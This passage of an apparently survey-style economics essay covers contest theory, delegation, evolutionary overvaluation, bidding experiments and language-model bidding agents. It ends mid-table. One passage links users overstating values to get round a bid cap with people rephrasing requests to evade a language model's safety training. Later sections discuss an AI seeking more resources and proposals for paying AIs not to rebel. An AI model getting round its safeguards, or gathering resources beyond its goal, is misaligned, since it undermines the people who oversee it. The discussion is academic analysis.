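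A favourite that values the prize at 4 commits to an effort of 1, which drives out an underdog that values it at 1. The underdog learns of this effort through a report that is nearly always right, but any effort could occasionally produce any report. If the underdog is sure that the favourite spends 1, it will treat any other report as a mistake and stay out. The favourite could then win with almost no effort, so it wouldn't spend 1. If neither side randomizes, the only possible equilibrium is the pair of efforts they would choose simultaneously, 0.64 for the favourite and 0.16 for the underdog.

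van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this relies on the players making definite choices. If the first mover sometimes varies its choice, a surprising report might be true, and the second mover has a reason to act on it. They show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that when errors are rare it comes close to the result with perfect observation.

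*Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes a laboratory experiment with four versions of a game similar to one of Bagwell's, each with reports of a different quality. People didn't ignore the reports in the way Bagwell's argument requires, and the behaviour of experienced players did not support his prediction.

A rival who has to pay to see the contract may be a more serious problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the first mover leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. If the rival is certain what the first mover has done, it has no reason to pay to check, so the first mover has no reason to do what the rival expects.

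But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reaches the opposite result for a contest in which the second mover can buy a more or less precise report of the first mover's effort. There is an equilibrium with some randomness in which commitment keeps its full value, and the first mover earns more than it would if the rival could observe its effort for free. Whether costly observation undermines commitment therefore depends on what the rival can buy. A contestant that wants to influence its rival is safer if the rival can check the commitment for free.

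### One agent for both sides

Both contestants could also hand their decisions to the same intermediary, such as a platform, a cartel or an AI agent, which could limit the fighting by telling both sides to spend little. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask when contestants would accept such a plan.

In their basic case, the intermediary can't punish anyone who opts out. Each contestant decides whether to take part before learning which efforts the intermediary will pick, and if one opts out, the other still makes the effort the intermediary planned for it. Suppose both value the prize at 1 and the intermediary has each spend 0.1. Each then earns 0.4, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium. But a contestant who opts out and spends 0.25 wins 71% of the time and earns 0.46, so the plan fails.

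Every other plan fails for the same reason. Take any planned pair of efforts, and add up what the two contestants would each gain by opting out alone and spending 0.25. Their shares of the prize always add up to 1, so the total splits into two separate terms, one for each planned effort x:

x + 1/(1 + 4x) − 3/4

This is zero when x = 1/4 and positive for any other effort, so the total is positive unless both planned efforts are 1/4. If the total is positive, at least one contestant would do better by opting out. Randomising between plans doesn't help the intermediary, because an average of positive totals is still positive. Both contestants will accept only the plan they would have carried out without an intermediary.

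Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove the same for any two-sided contest in which the shares add up to the whole prize and there is a pure-strategy equilibrium where each side would be strictly worse off if it alone changed its effort. The contestants can have different valuations and costs. With equal valuations, the result covers Tullock contests with an exponent up to 2. It doesn't cover the all-pay auction, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

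An intermediary that can punish defectors can do much more. If one contestant opts out of the plan to spend 0.1 each, the intermediary could make the other spend 1, so the defector could not profit from competing. Both would then rather stay in, provided they believe the intermediary would spend that much of the loyal side's resources. Compulsory lawyers also keep total effort low only if the rules stop clients from dismissing them, because each client in an equal contest would earn more by fighting in person.

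## Does selection favour contestants who overvalue the prize?

An inflated valuation can spread without anyone choosing it. Suppose several firms lobby for the same government contracts every year, and some of their founders happen to value winning at more than the contracts are worth. If those firms earn more than the others, they will have more money to expand, and new firms will copy them. Eventually most firms may overvalue the contracts, even though no owner was trying to influence a rival.

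Economists study this process with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) applies it to contests. Each contestant has preferences that determine how hard it fights, and the outcome gives it a material payoff, which is the own-terms payoff of the earlier sections. Preferences whose holders earn more then become more common, through inheritance, imitation or growth.

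In *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, Boudreau and Shunda (2012) apply this approach to what contestants think the prize is worth. They find that selection in a finite population leads contestants to overestimate the prize's material value and spend too much on winning it.

### Getting ahead by making everyone worse off

Suppose a population consists of two contestants whose true valuation of the prize is 1. If both act on that valuation, each earns 0.25. If one instead acts on a valuation of 2, it wins two-thirds of the time but spends 0.444, so its payoff falls to 0.222. Its rival's payoff falls further, to 0.111. The contestant that overvalues the prize earns less than before but twice as much as its rival, so its valuation spreads.

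Shunda (2010) argues in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests* that this happens because, in any contest, one side's effort lowers everyone else's chance of winning. A contestant that puts in slightly more than the equilibrium effort hurts itself a little and its rivals more.

The size of the effect is easiest to find by looking at effort first. Suppose n contestants, who make up the whole population, meet in one simple Tullock contest for a prize worth V. One spends y, each of the others spends x, and total effort is T. Each unit of effort brings in V/T and costs 1, so the first contestant's payoff exceeds each of the others' by

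(V/T − 1) · (y − x)

The contestant who spends the most has the highest payoff when total effort is below V and the lowest when it is above V. Selection therefore pushes total effort to exactly V, with each contestant spending V/n. A contestant who then deviates earns less than the others, because spending more raises total effort above V, where the extra effort loses money, and spending less lowers it below V, where the forgone effort would have been profitable.

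Contestants who all act on a valuation of a each spend (n − 1)a/n² in equilibrium. Setting this equal to V/n gives the valuation that selection favours:

a = nV/(n − 1)

In the indirect approach, rivals also adjust their effort when one contestant's valuation changes, but the result is the same. A contestant with a valuation above nV/(n − 1) spends more than its rivals and pushes total effort above V, while one with a lower valuation spends less and leaves total effort below V. In both cases, the contestant earns a lower payoff than its rivals. This agrees with Boudreau and Shunda's finding that selection on perceived prizes produces the same behaviour as selection on effort.

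For V = 1, the results are:

| Population | Valuation that selection favours | Effort each, true valuation | Effort each, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

After selection, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, so on average they gain nothing from competing.

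### Spite and overvaluation

Leininger studies contestants who care about their rivals' payoffs. A spiteful contestant maximises its own payoff minus a fraction α of its rival's. In a two-sided contest, this is equivalent to overvaluing the prize. Winning gives the contestant V and keeps V from the rival, which is worth another αV to it, so it fights as if the prize were worth (1 + α)V. At α = 1, it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs and acts on twice the true valuation, like the successful contestant in the population of two.

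In Leininger's model, contestants from a population of N compete in random pairs, and selection leads to α = 1/(N − 1). The equivalent valuation is NV/(N − 1), the same as when the whole population competes in a single contest.

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004) had already found this aggression when selection acts directly on effort. Leininger reports that they studied the general Tullock contest, in which effort is raised to a power r. If everyone competes in the same contest, total effort is r · V, which exceeds the prize's value V when r is above 1.

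A population can keep losing money in this way because quitting helps each rival more than it helps the quitter. Suppose four contestants compete for a prize worth 1 and r is 1.2. Each spends 0.3 for a one-in-four chance of winning and loses 0.05 on average. If one quits, its payoff rises to 0, but each of the other three now wins a third of the time and earns 0.033 on average, which is more than the quitter gets.

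When only the winner pays, as when cities bid to host the Olympics, Shunda finds that selection still raises bids but never above the prize's value. With two contestants and r = 1, selection raises each bid from a third of the prize's value to half.

Uncertainty about the number of rivals doesn't weaken the effect. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) models n potential contestants who each take part with some fixed probability. Selection raises effort to n/(n − 1) times the equilibrium level, whatever that probability is. If contestants choose whether to enter and must pay a fee to do so, selection can also make them enter too often. Their combined spending on fees and effort can then exceed the prize for any value of r.

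### Large populations

A contestant in a large population gains almost nothing by harming a rival, because that rival is one of many. In a population of 1,000, Leininger's formula gives a spite of about 0.001. In an infinite population, Boudreau and Shunda find that the perceived value of the prize equals its material value.

The effect persists in some large populations. If contestants meet in groups of three and can see one another's valuations, inflating a valuation still makes the two rivals put in less effort. The stable valuation is then 1.2 times the true one even in an infinite population, the same as when three equal contestants choose their valuations deliberately. More generally, according to Possajennikov, the slope of the best-reply curve determines both whether delegation is advantageous and whether selection preserves contestants who simply maximise their own payoff.

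Aggressive and mild contestants might also coexist. Konrad (2004) described altruism and envy in contests as an evolutionarily stable symbiosis, and Schmidt (2009) examined the stability of both in Tullock contests. In the simple two-sided contest, suppose the prize is worth 1 to every member of a huge population, but some act as if it were worth 2 and the rest as if it were worth 2/3. The aggressive type earns 0.375 against the mild type and zero against its own type. When a quarter of the population is aggressive, both types earn the same on average, about 0.28. But a newcomer that acted on the true valuation would earn about 0.30 in this population, so the mixture wouldn't last if such newcomers appeared.

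Wärneryd's *The Evolution of Preferences for Conflict* studies how aggression evolves. Leininger describes it as a contest model in which selection acts on contestants' costs of effort. A contestant that gives too little weight to its cost of effort competes like one that overvalues the prize.

### Why selection isn't a reason

Selection can explain why a contestant overvalues the prize without giving it a reason to start doing so. A contestant has a reason to change its valuation if the change raises its own-terms payoff. Selection only requires it to earn more than its rivals, which it can do by reducing their payoffs more than its own.

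In the population of two, the first contestant to act on a valuation of 2 earns 0.028 less than before but gets ahead of its rival. Once both act on 2, both earn nothing. If one then returned to its true valuation of 1, it would earn 0.111, which is better by its original goal. But its rival would earn 0.222, so selection would eliminate the true valuation again. With three contestants, there is some reason to exaggerate, and contestants would choose a valuation of 1.2, but selection raises it to 1.5.

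Selection also works when rivals can't see a contestant's valuation, whereas a secret delegate has no strategic value. Suppose two contestants each value the prize at 1 and spend 0.25. If one secretly starts acting as if the prize were worth 2, while the other keeps spending 0.25, the first spends about 0.457. Its payoff falls to 0.19, but its rival's falls further, to 0.10, because the rival wins less often.

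These models assume that every contestant has the same true valuation, so they provide little evidence about an underdog that repeatedly faces a stronger rival, for which overvaluing the prize can be much more harmful.

### Overconfidence

Contestants may also fight too hard because they are wrong about the contest. In the study by Ludwig and colleagues, a player underestimates its own costs. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also cite Ando (2004), in which an overconfident player overestimates the prize, and Deng and colleagues (2024), in which a player overestimates its rival's cost of effort.

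Santos-Pinto and Sekeris call these approaches isomorphic, but their effects on effort differ. Overestimating the prize and underestimating one's own cost both make a contestant exert more effort. A contestant that overestimates an equal rival's cost expects a weak opponent and may exert less. If both value the prize at 1 and the contestant thinks the rival's effort costs twice its true amount, the contestant exerts 0.222 units of effort in the equilibrium it expects, instead of 0.25.

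Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study players who overrate the effect of their own effort. Whether such overconfidence could produce the effort that selection favours, V/n each, depends on the number of contestants. By their formulas, no amount of it would make two or three equal contestants spend that much, so selection for high effort does not always favour overconfidence. Four equal contestants would spend V/n each if each thought their effort counted three times as much as it does, and five would if each overrated theirs by about half.

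### How much people overspend

In the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest, Millner and Pratt (1989) had pairs of people compete for $8. In equilibrium each would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 studies of contests between equals and reports significant overspending in 28. Median spending is 72% above equilibrium, and the 28 studies range from 10% to 256% above it. In some studies the average subject lost money.

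People overspend, as the evolutionary models predict, but their overspending doesn't change with the number of contestants in the way the models predict. If people spent what selection within their group would favour, overspending would fall from 100% with two contestants to 33% with four and 12.5% with nine. Sheremeta reports that Lim and colleagues found it rose instead, from 30% with two contestants to 61% with four and 230% with nine.

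Mistakes explain this pattern better. The equilibrium effort is smaller in a larger group, so someone who chooses almost at random is more likely to land above it. An earlier experiment by Sheremeta tested this idea by limiting how much subjects could spend. Four people competed for a prize of 120, so the equilibrium effort was 22.5. Those who could spend up to 60 averaged 29.3, close to the 30 expected from random choice, and those who could spend up to 40 averaged 21.0, close to the expected 20. But the larger budget also made subjects richer, which may have made them more willing to spend. The two studies without significant overspending both set low limits on effort.

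Choosing the wrong effort also does a contestant little harm. If three rivals each make the equilibrium effort, a fourth contestant that makes twice that effort still keeps 40% of its equilibrium payoff.

### Do people enjoy winning?

To account for the median overspending on its own, the joy of winning would have to be worth 72% of the cash prize.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, looked for such a motive among 144 students at Purdue University. Each student played 20 rounds of three kinds of contest, with a new random opponent every round. The prize was 100 francs, an experimental currency. Students chose an effort between 0 and 100, which cost them their effort squared, divided by 100. A student's performance was this effort multiplied by a random number. In one contest, the better performer won the prize. In another, a lottery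 decided the winner, with odds that depended on performance. In the last, the two players shared the prize in proportion to their performance.

| Contest | Random factor | Equilibrium effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance wins | 0.5 to 1.5 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| Better performance wins | 0 to 2 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Lottery | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
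| Shared prize | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Shared prize | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

In the lottery with the narrower random factor, the students' effort was 48% above equilibrium. Because costs rose with the square of effort, their average costs were about two and a half times the equilibrium level. Their average payoff was 19.7 francs, compared with 38 in equilibrium.

Students then played one contest for a prize of zero, after which they would learn only whether they had won. Anyone who cared only about money would have made no effort, but almost 60% made some. Nearly a quarter of all students made a positive effort of 10 or less, which suggests at most a weak desire to win. The 15 students who made the most effort in this contest also put in about 9 more units of effort than the others in the contests for money.

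This measure accounts for only a small part of the overspending. The average effort for a prize of zero was roughly 18 units, judging by the distribution that Cason and colleagues report. In their regression, each of those units is associated with 0.13 extra units in the lottery, which accounts for 2 to 3 of the 15 to 17 units by which the students exceeded equilibrium. One choice is a rough measure of a person's desire to win, so the true contribution may be larger. But Sheremeta points out that subjects may bid for a worthless prize because they think the experimenter expects it, or because they are confused, in which case the test would count mistakes as enjoyment.

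### Relative standing and framing

The same experiment gives little evidence that spite raises effort. Students chose whether another person received $2 or $1, and received $2 themselves either way. About 15% chose $1. These students put in slightly less effort than average in the lottery and the shared-prize contest, and about the average amount in the remaining contest. Cason and colleagues also found no significant link between effort and aversion to unequal payoffs.

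Other experiments had different results. Sheremeta cites Balafoutas and colleagues (2012), who found that spiteful people worked harder in contests, and Mago and colleagues (2012), who inferred from their subjects' spending that 67% were seeking a higher payoff than others in their group. Mago and colleagues' estimate is weaker evidence about motives than a separate test of spite, because they inferred it from the same spending it is meant to explain.

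How experimenters set up a contest also affects how much people spend. Sheremeta reports that people spend less if they earned their starting money than if they were given it, and less if they receive it gradually than all at once. They also spend less if they can see photographs of their opponents. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, players put in less effort when they shared the prize than in the lottery, though the equilibrium was the same. A fixed tendency to overvalue prizes would not produce these differences by itself. But effort stayed more than 30% above equilibrium even when players shared the prize, so the thrill of being the only winner can't fully explain the excess effort.

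### Selection in the laboratory

In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) exposed people to selection directly. In each session, four students competed repeatedly for shares of a prize of 100. After every round, there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of them. In half of the 24 sessions, the newcomer replaced the student with the lowest payoff in that round. In the other half, the computer chose at random which student to replace.

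The equilibrium effort was 18.75, while selection favoured an effort of V/n, or 25. Once enough students had played, those who faced selection spent 25.0 on average, compared with 27.7 under random replacement. Choices also varied much less under selection. Selection therefore made people less aggressive, which is further evidence that much of the usual overspending has causes other than selection.

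Selection worked mainly by affecting which students stayed in the game. Duffy and colleagues used each student's initial play to predict how long that student would survive under selection, and found no detectable difference in predicted survival between the two kinds of session. But when the lowest earner had to leave, students who began close to 25 tended to stay, and those who survived longer moved even closer to 25.

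The students facing selection also had a reason to care about their rank, because the experiment paid them for the last round before each replacement, and only those who stayed could be paid again. An owner whose investors will close the least profitable of four firms is in a similar position and might gain, even by its original goal, from a manager who overvalues the next contract.

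## Do users gain by overstating their wishes to software agents?

An advertiser on a search engine usually tells a program what a click is worth, and the program bids for it in thousands of auctions. The reported value works much like an acting valuation, so the advertiser can try to make the program bid more aggressively by reporting a larger one.

Most research on such agents concerns auctions in which only the winner pays, where the incentives differ from those in contests. An underdog in a contest may gain by acting on a lower valuation because it then wastes less effort, but a losing bidder in these auctions pays nothing and so saves nothing by doing the same. Overstating is also safer in these auctions because it costs money only when the bidder wins at a price above the prize's true value.

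### Learning agents in auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, modelled the problem as a game between users. Each user reports a value or a cost to their own learning agent, the agents play against each other many times, and the users judge the average result by their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan knew of no earlier model of this problem.

Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) applies the model to auctions. In the main simulations, each agent gives every possible bid a weight, increases the weights of bids that would have earned more in past rounds, and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights.

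In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding directly can do no better than to bid what the prize is worth to them, because the bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If two people value the prize at 1 and 0.5, the first should win and pay 0.5.

When learning agents bid with those values, the stronger agent still wins almost every time, but it pays only about 0.27 on average. It soon learns to bid above 0.5, and the weaker agent, which can't bid more than the value its user reported, then loses whatever it bids. Since none of its bids earn anything, the weaker agent never learns to prefer high ones, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5.

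A weaker user can exploit this low price. Suppose a user values the prize at 0.4 and the rival reports 0.5. If the user reports honestly, the user loses nearly every auction. If the user reports 1, the user's agent wins almost always and pays about 0.27, leaving the user about 0.13 per auction. Reporting only slightly above 0.5 doesn't work, because the user's agent then bids below 0.5 more often at the start, and the rival's agent learns to bid high.

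As the report rises, the average price falls towards half the rival's reported value. A weaker user can therefore gain only if its true value is more than half the value the rival reports. The user with a value of 0.5 in the first example would gain nothing by outbidding an agent whose user reports 1.

The incentive to overstate disappears in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The stronger agent saves money by bidding less, but if it bids too little, the weaker agent starts winning and learns to bid higher. Agents with values of 1 and 0.5 settle at bids of about 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a broad class of learning agents can settle only on this outcome, though they don't prove that the agents always settle. A user who values the prize at 0.4 but reports 1 against the same opponent would therefore pay about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 per auction.

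The table compares these results with those from the two kinds of contest, for a user with a true value of 0.4 and a rival whose report is fixed at 0.5. The contest figures use the earlier formulas and assume that the agents reach equilibrium for the values reported to them.

| Rules | Payoff from an honest report | Payoff from an extremely high report |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, learning agents | 0 | towards 0.15 |
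| First-price auction, learning agents | 0 | about −0.1 |
| All-pay auction | 0 | towards 0.15 |
| Tullock contest | 0.079 | towards −0.1 |

In the Tullock contest, the user would do best to report about 0.33, less than its true value, so the second-price result is a poor guide to contests in general. The second-price result also depends on how the losing agent learns. Kolumbus and Nisan cite work by Feng and colleagues in which the agents first bid at random for a long time. The weaker agent then learns to bid its full value, and the price is no longer low.

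The rival user doesn't need to see the exaggerated report, because the rival's agent responds to the bids. Repeated play can therefore replace the visible contract that a one-off contest requires.

### When both users misreport

In the users' game, too, one user can be aggressive and the other mild. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two users who each value a click at 1 and compete for two advertising slots, with the lower slot bringing half as many clicks. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each user pays their own bid per click. If both users report honestly, each earns about 0.52.

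In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 0.54. The first user then earns about 0.83 and the second about 0.5. Together they keep 89% of the value of the clicks, up from 69% when both report honestly, and the auctioneer earns less. But if both report very high values, both lose money.

Both users can also end up worse off in equilibrium. In Kolumbus and Nisan's version of the Cournot duopoly, each firm tells its agent what an item costs to make. Understating this cost has the same effect as paying a manager a bonus for sales, so the firms fall into the same prisoner's dilemma as the owners who offered such bonuses.

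In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, a user can often gain by misreporting if the other is honest. But when both users choose their best reports, they earn the same as if both had been honest.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) extends the idea to agents that can also pay one another. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) studied automated bidders that follow an advertiser's constraints, such as a budget, and found that advertisers can gain by misreporting those constraints in both first-price and second-price auctions.

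### Overstating to get around a limit

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general rule for how much a user can gain by misreporting. The maximum gain is the user's payoff from the best action that any report could make the agent take, minus their payoff from the action the agent takes after an honest report.

The rule follows almost directly from the definitions, since the report is the only thing the user controls. But it distinguishes an agent that plays badly from one that gives its user a reason to lie. An agent that bids 10 whatever its user reports may be useless, but its user can't gain by lying to it.

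The rule also implies that the incentive depends on the agent as well as the auction. If an agent doesn't learn and just bids the reported value, honesty is best in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, an honest user who won would pay exactly what the prize was worth and gain nothing, so the user should understate the prize's value. With Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents, honesty is best in the first-price auction instead.

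A limit on what the agent may do can give the user a reason to overstate. Suppose the prize in a first-price auction is worth 200 to the user, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A bid of x wins with probability x/300, so the user's expected payoff is

(200 − x) · x/300

The payoff is highest at x = 100, half the true value. Suppose a safeguard caps bids at 40% of the reported value. An honest report leads to a bid of 80 and a payoff of 32. If the user reports 250, the cap rises to 100 and the payoff to about 33.3. The best report is 1.25 times the true value, because 0.4 · 1.25 = 0.5.

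This user overstates its value, but its agent makes the same bid that an unrestricted agent would have made after an honest report, so it doesn't bid as if the prize were worth more than 200. The user also doesn't gain by making the rival retreat, since Dube's rule takes the rival's behaviour as given.

Dube proves a more general result for cases with a single best action. If a limit moves the agent away from that action after an honest report, but some other report would still produce it, the user can gain by misreporting. Dube suggests this may explain why people rephrase requests to get around a language model's safety training, though finding a wording that works may be hard.

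In July 2026, Dube tested the idea on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in the first-price auction described above, with instructions to maximise the client's expected surplus. Dube gave each model 25 reported values, from 50 to 650, and worked out which report would have been best for clients with true values from 100 to 300.

This time a softer cap left the first 40 units of a bid unchanged and kept only 40% of the rest. The models weren't told about it. When the client honestly reported a true value of 200, most models bid 100, which the cap reduced to 64. To bring the bid back up to 100 after the cap, the client had to report about 380.

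Overstating the true value by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.8 was profitable with every model, on average across the true values. Seventeen of the 25 models bid half the reported value every time, up to the rival's maximum of 300. With those models, the best reports averaged 1.76 times the true value and raised the client's payoff by 5.79, or about 18%.

The cap creates an incentive to overstate even where honesty would otherwise be best. Dube repeated the test with five models under second-price rules, and the best reports still overstated the value by a factor of 1.54 on average. A hard cap of 40 on every bid removed the incentive, because no report could produce a bid above 40. But clients lost 16.2 on average because they could no longer make the bids they wanted.

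Letting the model choose among permitted bids worked better. When Dube offered the same five models a short list that included the best bid, four of them chose it when their clients reported honestly, so those clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o chose a bid that was too high, and its clients would have gained by understating.

The agreement among so many models adds little evidence, because once a model bids half the reported value, the gain from overstating follows by arithmetic. Dube also imposed the cap from outside, so the test doesn't show that any model's own safety training has this effect. No real clients chose what to report, and the rival never adapted. It is still unknown what happens when every user overstates.

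### Do language models bid too much?

People tend to overspend in contests, and an agent with the same habit would overspend even if its user honestly reported what the prize was worth to them. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared five models with human bidders, whose behaviour they reconstructed from the statistics in published experiments. They told each model what the prize was worth to it and asked it to maximise its expected profit.

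In second-price auctions, people mostly bid more than the prize is worth to them. Among the models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku also overbid. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, while GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before bidding, bid almost exactly what the prize was worth to it. These models are mostly old now, and most of the newer ones in Dube's test found the best bid. A capable language model may therefore follow a strategic contract more closely than the human managers in earlier experiments did.

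Some models do overbid in longer games. *Cattle Trade* (2026) tests models on a game of auctions and bargaining, and describes a weaker model that repeatedly ran out of money by overbidding. Another model raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it. That might have been a mistake, or the model might have placed a high value on the card. One stronger model, however, made a net gain of about 1,800 points under the scoring rules by paying far more than face value to complete a set.

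### Contests in which everyone pays

Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. None used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. More recent work hasn't tested them either. For example, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses five games, including a Cournot duopoly and a second-price auction, but neither type of contest is among them.

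In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid against each other for shares of network capacity, under rules that give the same payoffs as a simple Tullock contest. When the prompt told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium effort.

A different prompt included an explanation that all the agents would gain by cutting their bids together, with instructions to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. With a prize worth 2 to each of two agents, the equilibrium bid is 0.5, but in one round they bid only 0.1 and 0.2. Over several runs, they approached the outcome with the highest combined payoff. Since the prompt spelled out the strategy, this isn't evidence that the models would have cooperated without those instructions.

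With the one-round prompt, these agents behave as the formulas for acting valuations assume. An underdog using such an agent against a similar one should therefore understate what the prize is worth. The experiment also shows that a user can change how hard an agent fights by rewording the instructions, without changing the reported value.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) had language models play a war of attrition, in which both sides' losses grow until one gives up. It tested whether the models could reach the theoretical equilibrium, not whether they hold out longer than people do.

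In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) asked more than 200 people and several language models in late 2025 to divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, each won by the candidate who visited it most. When the models joined the tournament, people still took all of the top ten places. People barely changed their strategies when they knew that models were taking part. The budget was fixed and unused trips had no value, so the game can't show whether people or models would overspend.

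In an all-pay auction, however, people did respond to what they knew about their opponent. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people compete for a prize of 100 points, either in pairs or against small neural networks trained on human bids. Players raised their bids in real time over 30 rounds, and both winner and loser paid their final bids. In about 14% of pairs, the average winning bid exceeded 100 points.

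The experimenters varied what they told people about their opponent independently of who the opponent actually was. Telling people that they faced or might face a human raised the typical winning bid by 6.7 points. Telling them that the opponent was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no detectable effect.

The description of the machine mainly affected how often people raised their own bids when they were already ahead. It had no detectable effect on how often they answered a rival's bid when they were behind, which is when a contestant would want them to give up. This gives little reason to expect that rivals would back down if they knew they faced an optimiser. The description also concerned how well the machine played, not how much it valued the prize.

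Playing against one of the neural networks lowered the typical winning bid by about 9 points, regardless of what people had heard about it. Yet both players made a profit in only 5% of these pairs, compared with 15% of pairs of people. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns winning with low bids, a pattern that was rare in the training data and that the networks rarely learned.

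## Would an AI with a bounded goal gain by competing as a maximiser?

In those experiments, the prize had a stated size, such as 100 points, but an AI with its own goal must first work out how much effort a prize is worth to it.

A linear maximiser never has enough of a resource, and every extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, but it doesn't value every prize infinitely. Suppose it competes for units of a resource by spending units of the same resource. It then values a prize of 100 units at 100, because spending 101 units to win it would leave it with less. Caring more about each unit wouldn't change this, because it would also care more about each unit it spent. Since it has no limit, it would compete just as hard for the next 100 units, and for the 100 after that.

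Suppose a bounded AI has no units and needs 20. It values each of the first 20 units at 1, as the linear maximiser does, and any further units at 0. If it needed 100 units or more, it would compete for a prize of 100 units exactly as the maximiser does.

### Spare resources

A bounded AI may also have resources that its goal doesn't need, so it loses nothing by spending them. Suppose an AI that keeps a hospital supplied with power competes with a linear maximiser for a supply contract, under the simple Tullock rule. The maximiser values the contract at 100, and the AI has 40 units of money with no other use. The AI spends all 40, the maximiser does best to spend about 23, and the AI wins 63% of the time. If the AI turned itself into a linear maximiser like its rival, it would want to save some of the money, so it would spend 25 and win only half the time. If the bounded AI had 100 spare units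 and spent them all, the maximiser would do best to spend nothing.

Brandauer and Englmaier find a milder version of this effect. In an extension of their model, countries differ in how much they give up for each unit of effort, and the country that gives up less should appoint a more radical minister.

An AI may seek more resources even after it seems to have reached its target. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might use any resources it can get to check again.

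A weak secondary goal can have the same effect. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the things they want that are easy to provide, but warns that this might sometimes leave more ambitious preferences to guide their behaviour. Suppose an AI has everything its main goal needs, and values each further unit of resources at a hundredth of the value of the units it needed. A prize of 100 units is then worth only 1 to the AI, but each unit it spends on effort reduces what it has by only 0.01 in value. The prize is therefore still worth 100 units of effort, and the AI competes like a full maximiser.

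### Risk-averse AIs

Some AIs might always want more but care less and less about each extra unit. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls such agents concave. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to be concave in money and other resources, so that people could afford to pay them not to rebel. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

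1 − e^(−0.01w)

which approaches 1 as w grows but never reaches it. This AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe.

Suppose it competes with a linear maximiser for $1 million that only one of them can have. If the AI spends x dollars and the maximiser spends y, the AI does best by making the following as small as possible:

e^(0.01x) · y/(x + y)

The first factor is the harm from spending x and then losing, and the second is the chance of losing. Their product is smallest when x + y = 100, so the AI spends just enough to bring the two sides' total to $100. In equilibrium, the AI spends one cent and the maximiser spends $99.99. If the AI could visibly change its objective, it would do best with one that made it spend a quarter of a cent.

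If the two sides instead divided the $1 million in proportion to their effort, the AI would face no risk. It always prefers more money to less, so it would compete like the linear maximiser, and each would spend $250,000. Risk aversion therefore makes an AI a weak competitor when it might fail to win the prize, but not when it is sure to get a share.

*Risk-Averse AIs* also asks whether such an AI might reason its way into a different attitude to risk, and finds little reason for it to do so. Nobody could exploit the AI through a series of trades. It would also reject a set of independent gambles if it rejected each one separately, so facing the same choice many times gives it no reason to change. These arguments don't cover rivals who respond to the AI's objective, but in the contest for $1 million such a rival would only give it a reason to become milder.

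### A prize that only one side can have

Suppose a linear maximiser and a bounded AI compete for an indivisible prize of 100 units. The maximiser values the prize at 100. The bounded AI needs 20 units and has no use for the other 80, so winning is worth 20 to it. We assume for now that the AI's effort is fully subtracted from its payoff, and that whatever it wins goes to its original goal even if it has changed its objective.

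| Bounded AI's acting valuation | Chance of winning | AI's effort | Maximiser's effort | AI's own-terms payoff | Maximiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 (the best choice) | 10% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
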